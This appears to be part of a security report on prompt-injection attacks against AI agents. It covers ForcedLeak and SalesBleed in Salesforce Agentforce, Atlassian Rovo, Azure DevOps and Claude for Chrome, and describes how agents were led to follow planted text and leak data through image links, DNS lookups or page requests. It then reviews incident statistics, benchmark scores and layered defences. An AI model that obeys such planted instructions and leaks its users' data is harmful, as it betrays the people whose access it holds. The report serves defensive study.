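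In 2025, researchers at Noma Labs showed that this was enough for an attack they named ForcedLeak. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) explains that the planted text went into the form's description field, which accepts about 42,000 characters, far more than a request for a quotation is likely to need. The text had no effect until an employee asked Agentforce to deal with the lead. The model then treated it as instructions, collected data from other records and put that data in the address of an image.

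Salesforce also had a list of approved image sources, but it had let its registration of one of the listed domains expire. Willison reports that the researchers registered the domain and watched customer data arrive in their server's logs. SecurityWeek notes that a real theft would have had a good chance of going unnoticed because the domain was trusted.

The list of trusted domains failed differently in the two products. In EchoLeak, the list included a Teams service that Microsoft still controlled but that would fetch content from anywhere. In ForcedLeak, the registration of a domain on the list had expired, so someone else could buy it. The ownership of trusted domains therefore needs regular checks, even when the list hasn't changed.

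Noma reported the flaw on July 28, 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. By September 8, Salesforce had recovered the domain, corrected its list and begun enforcing Trusted URLs, a control that prevents agents from sending output to addresses outside an approved list. The public learned of the flaw on September 25. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that Salesforce also advised customers to enforce the new control and search their existing leads for unusual submissions. The search mattered because a lead planted before the repair would still be in the database.

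Salesforce confirmed the fix to Hackread and called prompt injection "a complex and evolving area". Hackread gives ForcedLeak's severity score as 9.1 at first and 9.4 later, which is less disagreement than there was over EchoLeak's score. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Ravia describing ForcedLeak as a variant of EchoLeak adapted to Salesforce. The comparison seems fair, since both attacks began with text from a stranger and ended with an image.

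Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce professionals, quotes Noma as calling the expired domain "a trusted exfiltration channel". Salesforce's fixes focused on that channel and made it harder for data to leave, but they did not change who could write to the database or what an agent could read from it.

### SalesBleed and what the first repair left open

*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes SalesBleed, another attack on Agentforce, which Zenity Labs published on September 24, 2026, almost a year after ForcedLeak became public. Like ForcedLeak, it began with a submission to a Web-to-Lead form. An agent read the record during normal work, followed the instructions planted in it, and queried other records for company names and the size of pending deals.

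The data left through domain-name lookups. Before a computer can contact a website, it has to look up the site's numerical address in the domain name system. That query can reach a server run by the domain's owner, who may learn something from the name being looked up even if no page or image ever loads. The technique bypassed Trusted URLs, the control Salesforce had introduced after ForcedLeak.

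| Part of the chain | ForcedLeak, 2025 | Salesforce's reported response in 2025 | SalesBleed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Public lead form | Advice to check existing leads | Public lead form |
| Misplaced trust | The agent followed text in a customer record | None | The agent followed text in a customer record |
| Access | Other customer records | None | Other customer records |
| Way out | An image from an expired domain | Recovered the domain, corrected the list and enforced Trusted URLs | Domain-name lookups that Trusted URLs did not stop |

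The first repair had changed only the step in the last row, so Zenity needed to find only a new last step. Zenity reported the new attack in June, and Salesforce again responded by repairing the last step. On August 18 it finished fixing the Trusted URLs bypass, which stopped the attack. The lead form and the agent's access to records apparently stayed as they were.

There is a good argument for Salesforce's approach. A lead form is useless if strangers can't write to it, and Willison recommends blocking the route by which data leaves when the other conditions for data theft are hard to remove. But researchers found a gap in Salesforce's 2025 approved list and another in its stricter 2026 control.

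Salesforce and its customers could have narrowed the agent's access to records further, so that the same attack leaked much less. Zenity's researchers planted text requesting company names and deal sizes, but they note that they could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach, which in a typical installation includes the company's accounts and contacts. An agent that sorts new enquiries may need to check whether the sender is already a customer, but it probably does not need access to the size of every other customer's pending deals.

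Controls on outgoing data also cannot stop every kind of harm, because a deceptive message does not have to contain stolen data. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, a Japanese news report, writes that the attack could make Agentforce post phishing messages in Slack, Salesforce's workplace chat service. The planted text crossed from a public website to a private conversation. Employees who would be suspicious of an email from a stranger may trust a message from their own company's agent.

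Another disclosure came between the two. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an April entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that Capsule Security had found ways to steal data through public forms in Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents. Both vendors issued patches. Within a year, three security companies had used public forms to attack Agentforce.

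### Atlassian Rovo and the web-search setting

Rovo is an AI agent from Atlassian, which also makes the task tracker Jira and the document-sharing tool Confluence. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published in 2026, describes an attack that begins when a user finds a document online and uploads it to Rovo. In the demonstration, the document looked like a guide to organising a team's tasks but contained hidden text. The user then asked Rovo to organise the team's Jira tickets.

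Rovo searched Jira and Confluence, as requested. It also followed the hidden instructions and opened a web address on the attacker's site, with the contents of tickets and documents added to the address. The attacker could then read the data in the site's logs. Rovo never asked for approval. If the user reopened the conversation later, it showed only sensible suggestions about the tickets.

Switching off web search for Rovo did not prevent the attack. The setting stopped Rovo from searching the web but left it with a tool that could open a page at any address, including one the model had just made up. An administrator might reasonably have expected the setting to prevent the attack. The settings page did not show that this tool remained available, so the administrator would have had to test what Rovo could still do.

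Rovo acted with that user's permissions. PromptArmor says an attacker could take any data the agent could reach in Atlassian's products, as well as data from connected services. If a company had connected its file storage to Rovo, the attacker could therefore have taken files that had never been in Jira or Confluence. The attack would also have worked through a support ticket from an outsider or, if search was on, a web page instead of the uploaded document.

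Rovo's own page-opening tool made the request, so the attack did not depend on what the user's browser displayed, and a list of approved image sources like Copilot's would not have stopped it. Rovo also displayed images in its answers, which PromptArmor identifies as a second way for data to leave. If Atlassian had repaired only the page-opening tool, an attacker could have switched to images.

PromptArmor reported the flaws to Atlassian on May 23. According to PromptArmor, whose business is assessing the risks of AI products, Atlassian thanked it and assigned a case number, then did not answer several further messages over more than two months. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published. Publishing warned Rovo's users that they could not rely on the web-search setting, but it also gave attackers the same information.

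### A coding agent with a developer's permissions

Azure DevOps is a Microsoft service where programming teams store code, discuss changes and plan work. Underhill reported in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (July 22, 2026) that hidden text in the service could make a coding agent access sensitive data with the permissions of the developer using it.

The weakness is the difference in access between the person who wrote the text and the developer whose agent reads it. Suppose a contractor can write in one project, while the developer who reviews the contractor's work can read 30. If the developer's agent follows instructions the contractor planted, the contractor may be able to use the developer's access to the other 29.

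Limiting the agent to the developer's own permissions gives little protection against planted text, especially since developers tend to need broad access. The agent could instead use a credential that covers only the project under review. Tasks that depend on code from another project would then fail, and the developer would be tempted to restore full access.

Programmers may also be less careful with text in Azure DevOps than with email from strangers, because most of it comes from colleagues. Writing there requires some form of access, so the attacker starts with more access than the one who attacked Copilot or Agentforce. But large projects give access to many people, and one stolen account may be enough.

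### Four disclosures in July 2026

Four teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. *AI agent security*, an article in The Next Web (Constantin, 2026), describes all four. One used an email to plant false memories in an assistant, another used altered model weights, and a third used connectors that changed after a user had approved them. The fourth targeted Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model work with the web pages a user has open.

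Manifold Security found that any other extension in the same browser could make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Google Calendar. Claude for Chrome has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. Its code checked that a click had occurred but not that a person had made it, so another extension could fake one. Claude would then do the task with the user's access to Google's services.

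In this attack, the model received a legitimate task from its own extension. The attacker did not need hostile text to mislead the model, as in the attacks on Copilot and Agentforce, so even perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have helped. Google's services could not detect the attack because the requests came from the user's browser in a logged-in session. Only Anthropic could fix the flaw. According to Constantin, Manifold reported it in May, and the attack still worked eight releases later.

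Manifold rates the flaw as high severity by default, and critical if the user has turned on "Act without asking", a mode in which Claude reads the data with no visible sign. The actual severity also depends on what the hostile extension could do by itself. An extension with few permissions gains much more from Claude than one the user has already allowed to read every page. Users who check permissions before installing an extension with few of them would be misled, because it could reach more through Claude than those permissions allow.

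The boundary between extensions seems to have been a recurring problem. In May, CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension* described an earlier flaw that also let any other extension take control of Claude.

In August, Zenity demonstrated chains that went further. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, reports that a malicious email led Claude in Chrome to extract Gmail data, share the user's Google Drive with the attacker and compromise accounts including Slack. In another demonstration, a calendar invitation led Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, to give up local files and access to the user's password manager. These chains are plausible extensions of the earlier cases, because a browser agent can act in every service where the user is logged in, and many services let someone with access to the user's email reset a password. Zenity did have an incentive to seek publicity,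 since it had announced $125 million in new funding that week.

The four July attacks involved technically different flaws, although Constantin's headline calls them "the same". A missing check on a click is an ordinary programming mistake, altered weights are a software supply-chain problem, and a planted memory is a form of prompt injection. The attacks have similar consequences because agents now have so much access that any way of controlling one is valuable.

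### What the cases share and where they differ

In each case, an attacker used someone else's access, and the victim had done nothing unusual. An employee asked Copilot a question, a salesperson dealt with an enquiry, and a team member asked for help with a list of tasks. Advice to avoid suspicious links would not have protected them. They also could not easily have noticed the theft afterwards. In EchoLeak, the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image, and the Rovo user would have seen a normal answer.

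The stolen data often left by a route that was already known. Rehberger had shown in 2023 that data could be stolen through displayed images, and the same basic weakness appeared in Copilot and Agentforce in 2025 and in Rovo in 2026. Microsoft and Salesforce knew about it and had built controls against it, but the controls failed because of gaps in their details. Rovo simply displayed the images. A developer starting today could learn more from the failures at Microsoft and Salesforce than from Rovo's, since copying their controls without checking the approved addresses would reproduce the same gaps.

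The cases differ most in who could limit the damage. Microsoft could protect every Copilot customer by changing its own servers. Salesforce did most of the work to protect Agentforce, but its customers also had to check their records and could restrict their agents' tools. Rovo's customers had a control that did not do what its name suggested. When an attack crosses from an Anthropic product to a Google service and then to Slack, each company can reasonably regard part of the chain as someone else's responsibility.

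The vendors' speed also varied.

| Case | Reported to the vendor | Repair | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | About four months |
| ForcedLeak | July 28, 2025 | September 8, 2025 | Six weeks |
| SalesBleed | June 2026 | August 18, 2026 | Seven to 11 weeks |
| Rovo | May 23, 2026 | None by the time of publication | More than two months |
| Claude for Chrome | May 2026 | None by the time of publication | About two months |

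These times do not fairly measure how seriously each company took the problem, because Salesforce could recover an expired domain quickly, while Microsoft had to change several parts of a product that many organisations used. But customers were exposed for the whole period and, in most of these cases, did not know it. This makes PromptArmor's decision to publish before a repair easier to understand, since silence would have protected Atlassian's customers only if nobody else found the flaw.

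No one has publicly identified a victim of EchoLeak. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral make the weaker claim that there was no evidence of exploitation. The public record also lists exploitation as "none", but US officials entered that assessment on June 14, 2025, three days after the flaw became public. Microsoft's statement carries more weight because the company runs the service and could search its records for the attack.

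The evidence is less clear for the other products. The OECD's entry on Capsule Security's findings says that the flaws "were exploited in practice", but this most likely refers to the researchers' own tests, since the entry's text is AI-generated and describes a security company's discovery. The published accounts of ForcedLeak, SalesBleed and Rovo also describe demonstrations, and none names a company that lost data to a criminal. Customers who followed Salesforce's advice to search their old leads were best placed to find out whether anyone had tried the ForcedLeak attack.

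## How often these attacks succeed

Researchers staged the attacks on Copilot, Agentforce and Rovo, so those cases cannot show how often criminals carry out such attacks. Public evidence on that question comes from databases of reported software flaws, records of incidents, and tests that measure how often an attack works on a particular model.

A company would most like to know how likely someone is to successfully attack its assistant this year. That depends on how many attackers try, how often an attempt works, and how much the assistant can do once it is fooled. A test measures only how often an attempt works. Incident records reflect all three factors, but they leave out every attack nobody noticed or reported.

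### Flaws that need a model

In May 2026, Ma and colleagues counted how many reported flaws in AI software involve a language model. They took 230 open-source components listed on huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in AI software, and collected 2,888 flaws in them from three public databases. Five researchers traced how an attacker's input would reach the vulnerable operation. In 41 cases, the attack could work only if a model did something, such as writing a command or choosing a tool. Another 75 flaws were in software for language models but could be exploited without the model's involvement. The team judged the other 2,772 unrelated to language models.

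By this count, only 1.4% of the flaws needed a model. An earlier dataset the team examined had an even lower share, 11 of 1,229. The team excluded doubtful cases, so the true share may be somewhat higher. The share also depends heavily on which other flaws are counted. Huntr covers machine learning in general, and many of the 2,888 flaws are probably in programs that have little to do with chatbots or agents. Among the 116 flaws with some connection to language models, 35% needed one.

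The 41 flaws differ in what the application did with the model's output:

| What the model supplied | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Code or an expression that the application ran | 20 |
| A database query that the application ran | 7 |
| A choice of tool, or the arguments for one | 7 |
| Text that the application displayed unsafely | 4 |
| Structured output that other code parsed or acted on | 3 |

One of them was in Langroid, a toolkit for building agents. An attacker could get its document-chat agent to write a malicious expression in a field meant for calculations. The damage came when a data-analysis library evaluated the expression.

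Of the 41 flaws, 21 (51.2%) were rated critical. Ma and colleagues treat this as a sign that flaws involving a model are unusually dangerous. But nearly half of the 41 let an attacker run code, which tends to get a high severity rating in any software, so the ratings may reflect the sinks more than the model's involvement.

The size of the difference is also uncertain. The paper's abstract puts the critical share 15.5% above that of other flaws in language-model software and 30.3% above that of conventional software. The main text gives averages of 28.8% and 35.1% for what seem to be the same comparisons. The critical share is higher in both versions, but with only 41 flaws, chance alone could move the 51.2% share by about 15 percentage points either way.

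Flaws that need a model may also be harder to repair automatically. The team gave its flaws to 20 combinations of repair agents and models. Sixteen repaired nothing in at least one of three categories: generated queries (seven flaws), tool actions (seven) and displayed output (four). Because these categories are so small, a score of zero is weaker evidence than it may seem. On average, 72.3% of the generated patches passed either the security tests or the functional tests but not both, meaning that they blocked the attack but broke the feature, or kept the feature but left the flaw open to attack.

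### What the advisories are about

Shifat and colleagues began with a narrower set of 295 GitHub security advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 that mentioned language-model software. They removed those about unrelated packages and took a random sample of 100 from the remaining 260. Two people labelled each advisory with one or more categories from OWASP's 2025 list of risks.

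Supply chain risks applied to 44% of the sample, excessive agency to 20% and prompt injection to 18%. The supply chain label covers any risk from a dependency, and the technical flaws under it varied widely. An ordinary bug in a popular package can qualify even if nobody tampered with the package, so the 44% shouldn't be read as the share of cases like the malicious LiteLLM releases.

Thirty-seven percent of the advisories fitted several categories. For example, an attacker's text might manipulate the prompt, after which the application uses the output without checking it and a tool has the permissions to do harm. Counting each advisory under a single category would record only one of these weaknesses.

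All the weaknesses the team found were types that engineers had catalogued long before chatbots, mainly ones that let outside text become code or commands. GitHub's advisories have no field for whether a language model is involved, so finding out requires reading the descriptions. Keyword-based counts of "AI vulnerabilities" may therefore be unreliable. Of the 295 advisories that matched the team's keywords, 35 concerned packages unrelated to language models.

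Shifat and colleagues' figure of 18% for prompt injection is compatible with Ma and colleagues' 1.4%. The first team sampled software that mostly exists to run language models, while the second counted everything in a much larger collection. The first also asked which risks an advisory illustrates, while the second asked whether the attack strictly requires a model. The 18% comes from a sample of 100, so the share in the full set could easily be 11% or 27%.

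Both studies cover only open-source software, so they provide little evidence about attacks on products such as Copilot, Agentforce and Rovo. These products run on their vendors' computers, where a vendor can fix a flaw without publishing anything.

### OWASP's vote and its incident data

OWASP's list of the ten main risks used to rest entirely on practitioners' judgement. For the edition published in August 2026, the project checked their vote against records of incidents. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company that interviewed the project's co-chair Steve Wilson, OWASP gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. It then built classifiers to sort them, and 6,639 had enough detail.

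OWASP (2026) describes these as real-world incidents, but a vulnerability database mostly records flaws, many of which never harm anyone. The total could include a bug that a researcher found and a developer fixed the same week, alongside a real theft. The data is better than opinion alone, but it overlaps with the kind of evidence that Ma and Shifat's teams used, so it cannot serve as an independent check on their work.

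The vote counted for three-quarters of each risk's final score and the incident data for one-quarter. Invicti lists the result:

| Rank in 2026 | Risk | Rank in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 |
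| 8 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 |

Sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency ranked similarly in the practitioner vote and the incident data. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the data. Among the risks that ranked higher in the vote, prompt injection had the largest gap, and it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone.

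Prompt injection ranks first largely because of how the two sources are weighted. Suppose each source scored every risk from 0 to 1. If prompt injection got 1 from the voters and 0 from the incident data, its weighted total would be 0.75. A risk that got 0.8 from both would total 0.8 and rank higher. If OWASP's scoring works roughly like this, the voters must have put prompt injection well ahead of everything else, because sensitive information disclosure did well on both measures and still came second.

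Improper output handling fell the furthest, from fifth to tenth, which is surprising given Ma and colleagues' results. In 34 of their 41 flaws, the application ran, displayed or parsed something the model had written. The engineer Advait Patel told ReversingLabs that output handling dropped because the risks above it had become more urgent, "not because output handling got safe". Its tenth place on the list is not a good reason for developers to skip encoding the model's replies.

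### Is prompt injection overrated?

OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect". "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", it says in a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Invicti goes further and concludes that the low count means the defences are working.

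This explanation would fit almost any result. A high count would have confirmed that prompt injection was the main risk, and a low one supposedly confirms that people take it seriously. A sceptic can conclude from the same low count that practitioners have spent three years worrying about the wrong thing. Testing the explanation therefore requires evidence other than the incident data.

Strong defences don't seem to explain the low count, unless most of the protection comes from limits outside the model. Some well-defended products are hard to break, but Aim Labs got past all four of Microsoft's safeguards in Copilot, and Zenity defeated the control that Salesforce had introduced after the previous attack. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them.

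Two mundane explanations probably matter more. One is the way people classify incidents. Prompt injection is a method of attack, while several other risks on the list are results of an attack or weaknesses that prompt injection exploits. ForcedLeak began with planted text, relied on an agent with broad access to records and ended with leaked customer data, so an analyst could reasonably file it under prompt injection, excessive agency or sensitive information disclosure. A classifier working from a short account of the damage might miss how the attack began. Shifat and colleagues placed many advisories in several categories, which suggests that this problem is common.

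The other is visibility. A chatbot's false answer is visible to the person who asked, who may complain or post a screenshot. This may be part of why misinformation was so prominent in the incident data. A successful injection is often designed to leave a normal-looking answer. Even if a company discovers that data has leaked, its logs may show only an employee's assistant reading files that the employee was allowed to read.

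The record contains thousands of ordinary flaws but few confirmed injection attacks, and poor visibility is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Most of the 36 prominent cases that Brodt and colleagues collected over three years are demonstrations. For a company deciding what to fix now, an attacker is more likely to get in through a missing login than through an injection attack sent by email.

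But a ranking of risks should measure more than frequency. Nobody knows how to make a model immune to planted text, whereas developers know how to fix a missing login, and the damage grows as developers give models more tools. First place is defensible as a judgement about which problem will stay difficult, but it is a poor guide to what attackers did last year, even allowing for OWASP's defence effect.

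### Tests of recent models

Developers of the leading models now publish the results of prompt injection tests in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model before release. The results have improved very quickly, at least for Anthropic's models.

In February 2026, attackers often succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 when it controlled a computer through a graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's extra safeguards reduced their success rate over 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. In Anthropic's browser tests, attackers breached 119 of 148 environments (80.41%).

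Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview did far better. *Section 8*, a summary of its system card, reports that a single attempt through a graphical interface succeeded 0.43% of the time, down from 17.8% for Opus 4.6. It also reports that attackers breached one of the 148 browser environments without safeguards and none with them.

Later models have stayed near that level. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. The scenarios were not a random sample of what the model will encounter, and even if they had been, this result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%.

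The security firm Gray Swan runs a more general test, which has been used on several of these models. In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5's score on it as the best yet, and Opus 5 has since done slightly better. LivePI, another test of indirect prompt injection, allows some comparison between companies. The figures below come from The Decoder and from Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a public table of results from May 2026.

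| Test | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| LivePI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% |
| LivePI | Kimi K2.5 | 16.6% |
| LivePI | GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.2% |
| LivePI | GLM-5 | 27.8% |
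| LivePI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% |

The LivePI table gives one rate per model and no number of attempts, so its figures can't fairly be compared with Gray Swan's. In LivePI, attacks succeeded nearly three times as often against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as against Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, resisted attacks better than either the OpenAI or the Google model. A model's reputation for general ability is evidently a poor guide to how well it resists planted text, as the TicketOracle experiment also showed.

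TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's results, direct attacks on GPT-5.6 in chat rarely succeeded, while attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. This pattern is worse for safety than the reverse, because a stranger can use outside content to act with someone else's permissions. OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. If the improvement is as large as Anthropic's was in the spring, OpenAI's older figures will already be misleading.

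The same applies to every row of the table. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on November 9, and the two models it introduced have replaced some of those tested above. But many developers choose a cheaper model or keep an old one because their prompts work well with it, so the models now answering customers are probably weaker on average than those in the latest system cards.

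### What the test scores leave out

A test against fixed texts measures whether the model resists attacks that somebody has already written. Developers can train on similar examples, and Ye and colleagues' doubt that models recognise anything more general than familiar wording applies here. Anthropic partly addresses this by testing against adaptive attackers, who change their approach after a failure. Its system cards report those results separately for different settings, such as coding, and also include outside testers and a live bug bounty, which pays people for successful attacks.

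Even an adaptive test allows only a limited number of attempts. Fifteen is reasonable for a tester with hundreds of scenarios to cover, but an attacker who wants one company's customer list can keep trying for weeks. The results for Opus 4.6 at one attempt and at 200 show how much the number of attempts can matter. A single-attempt success rate alone is nearly useless to anyone whose application accepts unlimited free messages.

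A low success rate can also produce many victims when an attacker has many targets. Suppose a criminal sends 15 emails to each of 1,000 companies that run similar assistants, and the Gray Swan rates carry over. The criminal should expect to fool about 55 of the assistants if they use Opus 4.8, and about 20 if they use Opus 5. That is a large improvement for the companies as a group, but the criminal needs only one assistant with something worth stealing. Ordinary email fraudsters make a living from response rates far below 2%.

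Fooling the model is also only the first step of an attack. The harm to the 20 companies, if any, depends on what their assistants can read and do. These tests do not measure that because each developer decides it separately. A model's score can therefore make an application look safer or more dangerous than it is. For example, the click that another extension could fake in Claude for Chrome would have worked even if the model had a perfect score. An assistant with no private data and no tools could use the worst model in the table with little risk.

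Models may also behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note warning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and should be read together with findings on whether the model recognises evaluations. The note concerns tests of alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals its developers intended, but the same reasoning also applies to tests of attacks. A planted instruction may look more suspicious in a tidy test mailbox than among 4,000 real emails.

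### What criminals have done

Most confirmed criminal attacks on these applications have bypassed the model. The table sorts the main cases from earlier sections by whether the attackers had to mislead a model.

| Case | What the attackers relied on | Did a model have to be misled? |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM database flaw, 2026 | SQL injection in the gateway's login check | No |
| Malicious LiteLLM releases, March and October 2026 | Stolen publishing and source-code tokens | No |
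| Operation Bizarre Bazaar | Exposed model servers | No |
| Instagram account takeovers, 2026 | A missing ownership check behind a support assistant | Disputed |
| Malicious agent skills | Scripts and instructions that users installed | In some cases |

The Instagram case is the largest of these in which criminals got what they wanted by talking to a model, though if Meta's account is right, they never misled it. The breach lasted 44 days before Meta discovered it, even though the victims included owners of well-known accounts, who would have noticed quickly. A less noticeable attack, such as stealing documents through an assistant, could presumably last much longer.

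Attacks through agent skills come closest to large-scale criminal prompt injection. Even there, attackers often find it easier to use a script that steals passwords, because once it is running, it works without manipulating the model or the user.

Attempts at theft through planted text seem to be rare on the open web so far. Khodayari and colleagues found 13 requests for secrets or hidden instructions. Commercial manipulation is easier to find. Microsoft caught 31 companies trying to plant favourable memories in people's assistants. They used the same method a criminal would, with a milder aim and apparently little fear of being caught.

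Lists of AI incidents can make criminal use of prompt injection look more common than it is, because they often combine attacks on AI with attacks that use AI. OWASP's round-up for the first months of 2026, as summarised by Claw Times, describes eight major incidents. In one serious breach, attackers used Claude and other AI tools to find and exploit weaknesses in Mexican government agencies, so AI was the tool rather than the target. Another entry, a flaw in Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, is relevant here because criminals attacked the application itself.

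Few companies can determine whether an injection attack had any victims as well as Microsoft could with EchoLeak. A business that built its own assistant from a model, a framework and a dozen connectors may not have kept the necessary records. If its logs show only which tools ran, it can't tell from them whose instructions triggered those tools.

Money probably explains much of the criminals' preference. A thief can sell a stolen key the same day, at a known discount, to existing buyers. An injected email yields only whatever happens to be in the assistant's context window, and the thief still has to find someone who wants it. The exception is an assistant that can send money itself. Freysa's players kept paying for messages as the price of each one rose, which suggests that people will work hard to find wording that persuades a model when the tool call itself pays out the prize.

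## Defences at each layer

Careful prompts, filters and model training make a stranger's email less likely to fool the shop's assistant, but all three depend on a model judging text correctly. Permission checks, output encoding and network limits work the same way even when an email does fool the assistant. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian sort defences by layer (prompt, model, application and network) and consider those in the application's own code the most important, because they do not depend on the model behaving correctly.

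### Defences that depend on a model's judgement

The easiest defence to add is a sentence in the system prompt. It takes minutes and prevents many ordinary mistakes, but TicketOracle's hardened prompt still failed to block a planted review on one model.

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that screens text on its way into or out of the main model. The attacker then has to fool two models instead of one. In adaptive tests, where attackers can adjust their wording, filters with near-perfect scores against fixed attacks often let many attacks through. Filters also discard harmless text. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences, and two of the filters cut the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half. The shop would probably have the same trouble, because a genuine complaint like Dana's also contains an instruction.

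Some filters check the topic instead. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) considers a furniture shop's chatbot that refuses questions about anything but furniture. The classifier gives one answer for the whole message, so a message that is only partly about furniture may get through, including the unrelated part.

Training a model to rank its sources can greatly reduce successful attacks, but no published result guarantees a rate of zero. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian advise against relying on a model's resistance, because it depends on the provider, the prompt and the wording of the attack.

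### Checks that do not depend on the model

In the worst case, the model follows every instruction in a stranger's email by looking up another customer's order, putting the address in an image link and requesting a refund.

An ownership check in the order lookup stops the first step. The code adds the customer number from Dana's login to the query, so another customer's order number returns nothing. A read-only database account, like the one Pedro and colleagues gave their chatbot, prevents a manipulated request from changing an order.

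The shop could also replace the shared account with Dana's own token, as Include Security recommends. The login server would issue the token when she opens the chat, and it would allow only reading orders and expire after 15 minutes. A thief who copied it from a log could read one customer's orders for a few minutes, whereas the shared account's password would expose every customer's orders until somebody changed it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend giving a booking assistant only its user's rights and expect it to be no less useful.

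A stranger could still use an email to exploit Dana's own rights and send out her address. The web server should encode the model's reply so that Dana's browser displays an image tag as text instead of loading the image. If the shop wants to show pictures of kettles, its code can insert them from the catalogue by product number.

Encoding protects the browser but not the server, which can make its own requests. The shop's server needs to contact only a few destinations, such as the model service, the payment company and the courier, and a firewall can block the rest. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian advise blocking internal addresses in particular, including the services that give cloud computers their credentials. The code should also refuse redirects, which can lead from an approved address to an unapproved one. SalesBleed showed that these limits also have to cover domain-name lookups, and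 ForcedLeak showed that somebody has to check who owns the approved domains.

The parcel tracker is another company's code, so it should receive only the parcel number and run in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it cannot reach the shop's files or merchant credential. Sandboxes matter even more for agents that write and run programs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a data-analysis agent whose Python code runs in a sandbox with only the connections it needs. The sandbox protects the company's other systems without making the agent less useful, but the agent can still reveal data in the charts it produces.

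A separate refund service, which holds the merchant credential and checks each request, can also restrict refunds to the card that paid for the item. The stranger could then, at worst, trigger a refund to Dana that she had not requested, which gives a thief little reason to try.

None of these checks tests whether the reply is true. The model could still give Dana the phone number of a fake support line, and the web server would encode and display it like any other text.

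### Six design patterns

The checks limit what each action can do, but the model still chooses among the permitted actions after reading the stranger's email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose restricting that choice too. Once an agent has read untrusted text, they argue, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

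| Pattern | How the shop could use it | What an attacker can still influence | What the shop gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list, such as "show my last order", and never sees the result | Which listed action runs | Answers written for the customer's situation |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to its tool calls before reading any email | The details of those calls, such as the wording of a message | Changing course after reading something |
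| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each email and answers only yes or no | The answer about that one email | Anything that does not fit the fixed answers |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools without seeing emails, and another reads them but has no tools | The values taken from the emails | Plans that depend on what an email says |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the whole task before any email is opened | The values the program handles | Steps the program did not anticipate |
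| Context minimisation | The code removes the customer's message before the model writes its reply | The search made from that message | Replies that respond to its details |

For a customer-service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector and context minimisation. They assume the chatbot's documents come from the company's own staff, so the customer is the main attacker. The shop's assistant also reads a public mailbox, so it needs protection from strangers too.

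A version of map-reduce would suit the mailbox. A separate model call could read each email and return only an order number and one of five reasons for writing. A hostile email could then produce a false result for itself, but it could not affect how the assistant handled Dana's email. The shop would lose anything customers say that fits none of the five reasons, so it might send those emails to an employee.

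Planning first gives weaker protection than it may seem to. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to their boss. Text planted in a calendar entry cannot add a second email to the plan, but it can change the contents of the email to the boss.

### CaMeL

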